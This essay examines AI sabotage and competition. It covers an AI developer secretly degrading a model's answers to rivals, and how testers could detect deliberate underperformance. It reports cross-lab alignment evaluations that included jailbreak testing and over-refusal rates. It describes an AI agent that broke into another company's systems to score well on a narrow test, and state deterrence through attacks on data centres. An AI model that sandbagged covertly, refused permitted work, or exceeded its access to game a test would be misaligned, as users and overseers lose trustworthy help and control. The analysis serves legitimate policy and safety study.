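| Covert sabotage | Extra faults | Normal | Conceal the faults |
| Skills limited in training | Weaker | Mostly normal | As accurate as usual |
| Excessive caution | Invented rules | Invented rules | May or may not mention the rules |
| Ordinary unreliability | Faults | Faults | Sometimes wrong |

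Testers who try only a handful of projects could miss subtle sabotage. Suppose that 10 per cent of Claude's ordinary programs contain a serious fault. If sabotage raised this to 20 per cent, testers would need about 200 ordinary programs and 200 suspect ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If sabotage raised it only to 12 per cent, they would need about 3,800 of each.

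Testers would also have to make the tasks look like real work, since Claude may behave differently on tasks that resemble tests. Even a clear result would show only that Claude did worse on one kind of task. An independent auditor would need to see Anthropic's training data, filters and internal instructions to find out whether the company intended this. No such test or audit appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

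### Safety measure or commercial protection

Anthropic's safety reasons for the June safeguard predate the criticism of it. The system card refers to a risk report from February, four months before the launch, in which the company had already said it feared speeding up less careful developers. The filter was also limited to frontier language models, while a purely commercial one might have targeted makers of smaller, less dangerous models too.

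Other facts suggest a commercial motive. In the table of contents of its system card, Anthropic calls the first version "competitive use safeguards". The filter screened requests by subject, so it treated a rival with excellent safety practices the same as a reckless one. Howard's objection also supports this reading, because a company concerned only about the pace of AI development would have reason to restrict its own research too. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, which gave it a strong interest in protecting its lead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a largely favourable review by thezvi, still describes the restriction as a measure to keep rivals from using the model for advanced machine learning.

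Both motives were probably at work. A developer that sees itself as more careful than its competitors will regard slowing them as good for both safety and business. It then has little reason to ask which motive is stronger, and outsiders can't tell. The same applies to Fable 5.2, since weaker research skills could both slow dangerous progress and make the model less useful to rivals.

The secrecy is harder to justify on safety grounds than the restriction. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days but kept the filter, which suggests that it did not consider hiding the limit essential. During those two days, the safeguard met much of the definition of sabotage, because it was deliberate and could have damaged a rival's work by giving poor help instead of an honest refusal. But there is no evidence that Anthropic meant to gain an advantage this way, or that any rival's project suffered.

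### Whether the limits caught safety research

Understanding AI reports that critics feared the June safeguard would prevent academics from measuring the model's abilities and doing AI research in the public interest. Anthropic maintained that it would not affect the vast majority of AI research, but admitted that it had made its filters broad to launch Fable sooner and would make them more precise later. The day after the launch, for example, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable what protein was, and the biology filter triggered a switch to the older model.

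Futurism quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis complaining that Fable's filters were interfering with its work on inference (running finished models) on AI chips. Running a model efficiently is different from training a new one, but the code is similar, and safety researchers write such code too. The complaint therefore makes it plausible that the filters affected some safety research, though it doesn't document a case.

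No confirmed case has emerged, but the safeguard was designed so that the people affected would not notice it. A safety researcher who received a weakened answer on 9 or 10 June may still believe it was the best Fable could do. Anthropic could check its records for such cases and tell the organisations concerned.

There is firmer evidence that safeguards interfered with independent measurement of what a model can do, which is one kind of safety-relevant work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when testers left out the questions it refused, but 55.56 per cent when they counted refusals as wrong answers. The biology and chemistry filters probably caused most of the drop, since the questions have little to do with building AI models.

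### Visible and hidden limits

Testers could measure this effect because the filters were visible. In another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself. When the safeguards handed tasks to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent. The combined rate was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15 per cent of the tasks. If the limit had been hidden, the testers would have seen only the combined rate and might have mistaken it for Fable's real ability.

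Secrecy helps the seller because people with bad intentions can learn from a visible refusal what the filter catches. To compensate, a seller that refuses openly may have to block a wider range of requests. After the reversal, Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its filters. A researcher with a harmless project could therefore be more likely to run into a visible limit than a hidden one.

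But hidden limits also burden customers whose answers are never weakened, because those customers can't be sure of that. Suppose checking an answer takes a researcher one minute and relying on a secretly weakened one wastes 1,000 minutes. If the researcher trusts Anthropic's estimate that 0.03 per cent of requests are affected, the expected loss is 0.3 minutes per answer and checking is not worthwhile. If the researcher suspects the share is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 minutes, and it makes sense to check every answer. The burden depends on the share customers suspect, even if the true share is tiny. The June episode may have added to this burden in November, when users whose projects had failed already knew Anthropic had once secretly weakened answers.

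The difference also affects the shared risk of accidents. A rival can replace help it knows it has lost, but if the limit is hidden, it may release a model whose safety tests contain errors it never noticed. A developer that says it fears others will build powerful systems without adequate safeguards could therefore make that problem worse by hiding the limit.

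## Cutting off access, taking secrets and damaging systems

A developer can openly cut off a rival's access to its models instead of secretly weakening their answers. Anthropic did this to OpenAI in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought.

### OpenAI's access to Claude

OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through Anthropic's programming interface (API) and was comparing Claude with its own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that the comparisons covered coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code in the run-up to GPT-5's launch. Anthropic's terms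 forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to develop competing products.

OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that the whole industry tests other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called the decision disappointing because OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic promised that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

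Anthropic's promise is hard to apply because the same comparison can serve both safety and competition. Suppose OpenAI finds that Claude handles a conversation about self-harm better than its own model does, and retrains its model to match. OpenAI's model would then be both safer and a stronger competitor to Claude. Under the promise, Anthropic would have to decide whether such a test counts as a safety evaluation or as product development. An outside body could make that decision with less of a conflict of interest.

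It is unclear whether OpenAI lost any safety tests as a result. The decision probably did little to delay GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August. On the available evidence, the decision doesn't meet the definition of sabotage, because Anthropic refused openly and was enforcing terms that protect its technology.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI gave SpaceX notice on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, and that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It claimed that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also had only a limited time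 to cancel its contract with Cursor after a change of owner, which helps explain why it acted so soon after the purchase.

The withdrawal may also have had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that it would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, so OpenAI would have retained some revenue while making a competing tool less convenient.

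The cut-off never took effect because OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The agreement contains stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details.

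The reversal fits OpenAI's stated reason, since it restored access once it had better protections, but it would also fit a threat made to win a better deal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. Neither guess is confirmed. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to damage Cursor, it would have had little reason to give the company Astra.

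There is no sign that the dispute harmed anyone's safety research. A longer dispute might have done so if safety researchers at SpaceX had relied on OpenAI's models to write their code, but they could have switched to another supplier.

### Rivals testing each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI were cooperating on safety research weeks before Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August, after the dispute over access had begun.

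Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, explain why Anthropic took part. Companies do much of their alignment evaluation internally and publish it late or not at all, so each can miss problems that another would find. There are also more situations in which a model might misbehave than any one team can explore.

How much a second set of tests adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each company's tests find 80 per cent of a model's serious faults. If the two sets miss faults independently, the second finds 80 per cent of what the first missed, and together they find 96 per cent. If both miss the same faults, the second set adds nothing. The real benefit was probably in between, because OpenAI (2025) found that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research but some covered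 less familiar areas, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

Neither company gave up much by helping its rival in this way, either. The models were already on sale, so the tests could not delay their release, and neither company had to reveal its training methods. Each did relax some external API filters that would have interfered with the tests. A rival with ordinary customer access would not have had this help, so a promise of continued access is less useful if it doesn't include the relaxed filters.

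Anthropic used a version of Claude to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another Claude model to score the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including some for advice on planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most tests. All the models sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily, but Bowman and colleagues were less concerned about this in o3 than in the others. However, o3 wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of the conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

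OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. Refusing avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

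Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic learned about its own models' limitations from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its tools. OpenAI learned that its reasoning models did well on tests it had not designed. Anthropic also found weaknesses involving harmful requests and flattery that OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 improved on both, but doesn't show that Anthropic's tests caused the improvement.

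The students in Carpenter and colleagues' envelope experiment marked their competitors down when this could win them a bonus. Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar temptation, since a bad report could drive away a rival's customers. Yet each published results in which the other's model matched or beat its own. They exchanged their findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which also gave each a chance to object to unfair claims. Each was also about to publish a report on the other, so either could have responded to an unfair report with one of its own.

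The results are still a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic could not test o3-pro because the model did not work with Anthropic's software, and it knew its own models better than OpenAI's. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations designed to defeat OpenAI's models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. The tests also do not show how rivals would behave if a bad result could stop a new model's release. Companies would then be much more tempted to exaggerate a rival's faults or hide their own.

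### The xAI suit against OpenAI

The lawsuit that xAI filed against OpenAI in September 2025 has so far failed. xAI claimed that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal secrets, or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there.

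Lin let xAI file a new version of its suit, which centred on a former senior engineer, but dismissed it on 15 June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to reveal confidential information about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal.

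The second dismissal was "with prejudice", so xAI cannot file the claim again. It could still appeal, and MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 13 July that it had. No court appears to have ruled on the appeal by early December.

At this stage, a judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a valid claim against the defendant. Lin ruled that they would not, but that doesn't establish that nobody took xAI's code. The claims against individuals are a separate question, because an employee can take secrets without the new employer asking for them.

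OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees. *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid* (Clough, 2026) reports that xAI denied suing frivolously or in bad faith, saying it had evidence that former employees took confidential information. A finding of bad faith would give some support to the view that xAI used the lawsuit as a weapon, but losing the case does not by itself, since companies often lose cases they sincerely believed in.

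The accusations concern code and other secrets behind a commercial chatbot, and there is no evidence that anyone damaged or took safety research. Such lawsuits could still affect safety work if researchers who change jobs become afraid to discuss how their former employer tested its models. Lin's distinction between asking about past work and encouraging theft should reduce that fear somewhat.

### An insider at ByteDance

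The clearest publicly known case of deliberate damage to AI training involved an intern, and there is no sign that a rival company was behind it. In October 2024, the Chinese technology company ByteDance said it had fired the intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference did not affect its commercial products or large language models, and that online claims that it had involved 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

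ByteDance had little reason to invent such an embarrassing incident, so its announcement is fairly good evidence that the interference took place. It is weaker evidence of how much damage there was, because the company had an interest in reassuring its customers. Unconfirmed reports claimed that the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out its computing resources. If so, the case is more like the office rivalry Lazear first wrote about than a contest between companies.

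The ByteDance incident shows that someone with ordinary access to a company's systems can disrupt its research. A rival could try to recruit such a person, and the damage could be hard to detect because training runs also fail by accident. ByteDance did not report any harm to safety research, but an insider with access to a company's safety tests could alter their results in much the same way.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

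On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been broken into, and it suspected that an AI agent had acted on its own. O'Brien reports in *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and hacked a rival* that the agent's sophistication led the company to suspect one of the leading AI developers. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) dates OpenAI's admission to 21 July.

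After working with OpenAI for about a day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI said its models had gone to extreme lengths to do well on a narrow test. Delangue's judgement carries some weight because his company was the victim and had good reason to be angry, but he reached it quickly and relied partly on what OpenAI told him.

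Before the admission, it would have been reasonable to suspect a deliberate attack, because Hugging Face distributes openly available models that compete with OpenAI's and the intruder was evidently skilled. But the intruder's skill did not show that OpenAI intended an attack. To establish intent, investigators need to know what instructions a company gave its agents, what its staff knew, and whether they tried to stop the agents once they found out. The company under suspicion holds most of that evidence.

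A victim could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. Now that an AI agent has accidentally broken into another company, a developer that attacked a rival on purpose could claim that its own agent had done the same. Tamper-proof records of agents' instructions and actions, held by someone outside the developer, would make that claim easier to check.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which caused the intrusion, paused some of its work after this and other incidents.

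### Safety rules as a way to burden competitors

A company can also weaken its rivals by supporting rules that raise their costs more than its own. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that sells below cost to drive out competitors loses money at first and must hope to recover it later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, because they have to charge more or sell less.

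The strategy usually raises the company's own costs as well. It is profitable if the price the company can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost:

gain = (rise in price − rise in average cost) × quantity sold

Suppose a new rule requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. A large developer with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents per subscriber, while a small one with 2 million pays $10. If the small developer leaves the market and the large one can charge 50 cents more a year without losing subscribers, the large one makes a net gain of 30 cents per subscriber, or $30 million a year. If the rule exempts small developers, the large one still pays $20 million but gets no such benefit.

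Critics accuse the leading AI developers of this strategy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others think closer scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public protect established companies instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it independently. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they stand to benefit if governments make open ones harder to release.

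Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse once the weights are public. The engineering point is correct, and supporters of open models don't dispute it, but they see it as an advantage that no single company controls who can use a model.

Sacks's charge is strongest for rules that only open-weight developers would struggle to meet. A rule that developers must be able to shut off a model after release would barely affect Anthropic, which can already do so, but would effectively ban open weights. The charge is weaker for rules that fall mainly on large companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, reserves its strictest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a high threshold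 of computing power, so small competitors don't bear the cost of those duties. Anthropic might still gain a little over other large developers if it already does more of what the law requires, but the costs are unlikely to drive any of them out of the market.

A safety rule is better judged by whether it reduces a serious risk at a reasonable cost, and whether a cheaper rule would do the same, than by whether its supporters' motives are commercial or sincere. A government could, for instance, require safety tests only for the most capable models, open or closed, and pay for some of the testing at small companies. If a large developer opposed changes that eased the burden on its competitors without losing the safety benefit, that would be evidence for Sacks's view.

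Strict rules also differ from sabotage in that they usually make competitors do more safety work. Restrictions on open weights could be an exception. Researchers outside the large companies need access to a model's weights to study its internal processes, and the developers of closed models rarely provide it. A rule that kept dangerous models from people who would misuse them could therefore also deprive independent safety researchers of the models they study.

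## Sabotage between states

A government can damage a foreign AI project in ways no company could get away with, because it has spies, military hackers and missiles, and foreign courts have little power over it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that fear of such attacks could restrain the race to superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

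### From spying to physical strikes

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, summarises a forecast that great powers will stop one another from developing superintelligence by force, because each will fear for its survival if a rival alone develops it. In this forecast, they will use cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires.

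The threat of sabotage comes mainly from the state that is behind, currently China. The United States could make the same threat if China took the lead. One state's aggressive bid for dominance over the others would trigger an attack, but ordinary commercial AI would not.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of steps a state can take against rivals' AI projects, each harder to deny and more likely to provoke retaliation than the one before. The state first spies on the projects. If it discovers a bid for dominance, it can use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil the training of new models. It can then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally to physical strikes.

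The threat of sabotage could slow the race even if no one carries it out. A government that expects to lose its data centres just before they produce a superintelligent system has less reason to rush and more reason to negotiate over how both sides proceed. But the government must know about the threat. Sabotage that looks like bad luck may delay a project, but it won't persuade the government to slow down or negotiate.

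### What a threat has to outweigh

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models the decision that a threat of sabotage would have to change, but does not include sabotage itself. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner receives a payoff of A, and the other country receives B because it can still use the technology later.

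If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost of c on both, for example because the resulting system escapes control. Accelerating against a slower rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, let A be 100, B 20, x 0.3 and c 10. The left side is then 16, so accelerating pays. The table gives each country's expected payoff, with country 1 first:

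| | Country 2 at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 at baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c rises to 20, accelerating alone brings 56 instead of 60, so each country does better to stay at the baseline if it expects the other to do so. If it expects the other to race, it should race too, because it would get 40 instead of 24. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this model however large the shared cost is, because one country's acceleration already exposes both to the full cost.

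In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from their existing AI in the meantime. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. A country earns 5 per round when both go slowly, 6 when it accelerates alone and 4 when both accelerate. With the other numbers from the first example, permanent restraint by both is worth 105 to each country. Accelerating is worth 120 if the rival never reacts, so restraint fails in that case. But restraint can last if the rival would notice the breach and accelerate in every later round, because breaking the agreement is then worth only about 89.

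A threat of sabotage would add another punishment. In the single-choice example with c at 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone. If a successful attack would reduce its payoff by 10, it should hold back only if the chance of one is above 60 per cent. For an attack to succeed, the rival has to notice the acceleration, decide to attack and do enough damage. Even if each step has an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the combined chance is only 51 per cent, which is too low to deter the country. If the country expects its rival to race as well, it gains 16 by accelerating, so even an attack that was certain to succeed would not deter it.

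This calculation treats the attack as a fixed loss, although a real attack would also change who is likely to finish first. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks and rewards the same way. But the country that is behind may see much more danger in losing, and so be more willing to attack than the leader expects.

### Noticing a bid for dominance

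*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that a rival's project is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines, but they can't show what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run experiments that make later training much more efficient. A state that waits for clear proof of superintelligence might be too late to attack.

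Spies could fill some of the gap. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, says he assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. He acknowledges that there is little public information about this. If he is right, China could watch American projects closely. But a threat that depends on spies weakens whenever companies improve their security, including for ordinary commercial reasons.

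Even a well-informed rival must decide what it will not tolerate. An "aggressive bid for dominance" could mean a very large training run, a military project or the use of AI to automate AI research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty with an international monitoring body but concedes that it is hard to distinguish harmless from dangerous AI activity. Both sides can easily misjudge a vague limit. A precise limit, such as a cap on the computing power a country may use for training, is easier to enforce, but a country can advance right up to it. Such a cap may also become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

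### How long the damage would last

An attack on data centres may have only a brief effect because countries keep adding new ones. Suppose a country's computing power triples every year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it, but deliveries of new chips continue as planned. Without the attack, a country that started with 100 units would have 300 a year later. After the attack it has 10, and a year later it has 210. It would otherwise have reached 210 after about eight months, so it is about four months behind. After another year, it is only about five weeks behind. The real delay is longer because the country also misses some research in the meantime.

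The attacked country's government could shorten the delay by redirecting surviving chips from customers to research. Kokotajlo estimates that the leading companies use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training. A company that lost half its chips in an attack could therefore keep all its research going by cutting off its customers. An attack could even speed up the leading project if the government responded by giving it other companies' chips.

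Destroying chip factories would have a longer effect, because the country could not easily replace them. But the factories that make the most advanced chips are mostly in Taiwan, so attacking them could start a much larger war. An attack would also do little to stop a project that already had the chips it needed.

A short delay can still matter if the attacker is only a few months behind, or if the two sides use the time to negotiate. It cannot support a lasting stalemate unless the attacker is willing to strike again whenever the target rebuilds.

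### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-measured precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted responsibility. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed and hid its changes to the control software from the operators.

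In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Iranian plant. The estimate relied partly on reports by international inspectors, who regularly counted the machines. Some may have failed for other reasons, since that type of centrifuge often broke down.

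Estimates of the delay vary much more. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka pointed out in The RUSI Journal in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposedly destroying its centrifuges. Both claims could be true if capacity would otherwise have grown faster, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack.

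Iran replaced the damaged machines and kept expanding the programme. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems, but only for a limited number of centrifuges. Iran also built up its own capacity for cyberattacks. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks and other targets between 2011 and 2013, though it's unclear how far Stuxnet motivated the attacks.

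The 2015 nuclear agreement had a larger measurable effect than Stuxnet. Under it, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. The evidence from Natanz suggests that destroying a ninth of a programme's equipment does not make a determined government give up, though supporters of sabotage can argue that Stuxnet bought time for the talks.

An AI project might recover faster than Iran did, because copies of its software and models can survive the loss of a building. AI projects also have no equivalent of the inspectors at Natanz, so an attacker would find it harder to tell how much damage the attack had done.

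### Escalation

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a missile attack on either one's territory could lead to war. A government may therefore doubt that its rival would carry out a threat to launch one. If it acts on that doubt and is wrong, the result may be much worse than the AI project the threat was meant to prevent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states explain in advance which steps they would take, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures make it less likely that a limited strike will look like the start of a general war, but the target could still treat it as one. Scher includes both sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure among the possible ways to enforce a treaty. Sanctions are easier to reverse, but they may take effect too slowly to stop a project that is months from completion.

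Secret cyberattacks carry less risk of open war because the target can ignore them without losing face. But the target may repair its systems and close the security holes the attacker used, so the same attack may not work twice.

### The target's safety work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that deterrence will leave more time to make AI safe. Whether an actual attack does so depends on how the target uses its remaining resources. Suppose a project has 100 units of computing power, with 90 for capability research and 10 for safety research, and needs 12 months to build its next system. An attack destroys 20 units at the start. The table compares three responses:

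| Response | Units for capability | Units for safety | Months to finish | Total safety research (units × months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Cut both in proportion | 72 | 8 | 15 | 120 |
| Protect safety | 70 | 10 | 15.4 | 154 |
| Protect capability | 80 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |

If the project cuts safety and capabilities research by the same proportion, the delay only makes up for the lost computing power. Safety benefits if the project protects its safety research, but a government that has just been attacked has a strong reason to cut that research first. It may fear another strike, or believe its rival is using the delay to overtake it. But some safety work needs people's time more than chips, so even a project with few chips left could use the extra months to review its plans and tests.

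The effect also depends on what the attacker hits. The loss of a data centre is obvious and need not damage the tests of the finished system. Secretly spoiling a training run is less provocative but may be more dangerous, because the resulting model could behave in unexpected ways. An attacker could also falsify safety test results, and Stuxnet used a similar trick. The security company Symantec reported in 2013 that an early version closed valves to build up pressure in the centrifuges while playing operators recordings of normal readings.

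The threat of sabotage alone can also harm safety work. A state that expects an attack may move its project to a secret, heavily protected site. Independent researchers could then no longer test its models, and staff who noticed a danger would have fewer people to warn. The secrecy would also make it harder for the rival to tell whether the state was holding back its AI development, which could provoke the attack the state was trying to avoid.

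### Data centres built to be destroyed

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a different use of threatened sabotage, as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Its *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction, in a scenario where the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* groups the plan with MAIM, since both would sustain cooperation by threatening the other side's data centres. Unlike MAIM, which relies on weaknesses that each side would prefer not to have, Plan A has each side deliberately give its rival the means to destroy its new computing power.

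Under what Kokotajlo calls "mutually assured compute destruction", each side must be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement began. Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume at a much higher speed. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The other is to build American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips to prevent the rival from taking them.

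He argues that this would be far less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at data centres in northern Virginia, though he accepts that it still could. The plan would also make it easier to observe a rival, because each country would declare its computing power and let the other inspect it. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments can find. He argues that a secret project using the remaining 1 per cent would fall behind the open ones. If the secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do so within a few months of discovering the breach.

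One reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case destroying large data centres would achieve little. Another reader answered that the plan also tries to slow research into such methods. It is uncertain how well that would work, because an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

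Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* accepts the need to slow down but doubts that the threat would remain effective. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a breach would be too late. The cheating country could also copy its models and research to another site before it lost its data centres.

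Forethought is most worried that neither government would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack would here stop it from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the plan would give it 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040, compared with 35 per cent for the United States. If both sides destroyed everything built since the agreement, only the chips they had kept in storage would remain. China would have 8 per cent of those and the United States 80, so China would lose most of its own gains by punishing the United States.

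Forethought points out that each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, or the other could quickly rebuild. The economic damage would be enormous, because by then these would make up most of the physical economy. A government would probably accept such losses only if it was convinced the alternative was a catastrophe, and leaders who believed this when they signed might have left office by then.

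One alternative is to stop building computing power and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. There would then be less to destroy if the agreement failed. But better software is easier to steal for secret projects, and the resulting systems may be harder to understand. Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because a country would find it easier to add computing power later than to destroy what it had already built.

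Forethought also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. That would make the threat more believable, but Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first, or to destroy them in response to a false alarm. Even a very reliable system might not be reliable enough. With a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, it would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one in ten years. Requiring a person to confirm each alarm would lower that risk but bring back the hesitation that the automatic system was supposed to remove.

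## Models of holding back a release

A developer can also gain on its rivals without damaging anything, by choosing when to release a model. Economists study such decisions with timing games, in which each player mainly chooses when to act. Preemption, or moving early to deny a rival the advantage of being first, brings releases forward, while the value of waiting for better information delays them. In a war of attrition, each side waits for the other to accept a loss first, which can delay either a release or a halt to dangerous development.

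### Preemption

Suppose two developers have similar models almost ready. Releasing first is worth 10 today, and each month of further work adds 2, up to 30 after ten months. Releasing second is always worth 16. A developer without a rival would wait the full ten months. With a rival, each would rather release just before the other than release second, so the first release moves earlier, to month three, when releasing first is also worth only 16. Both developers then end up with 16.

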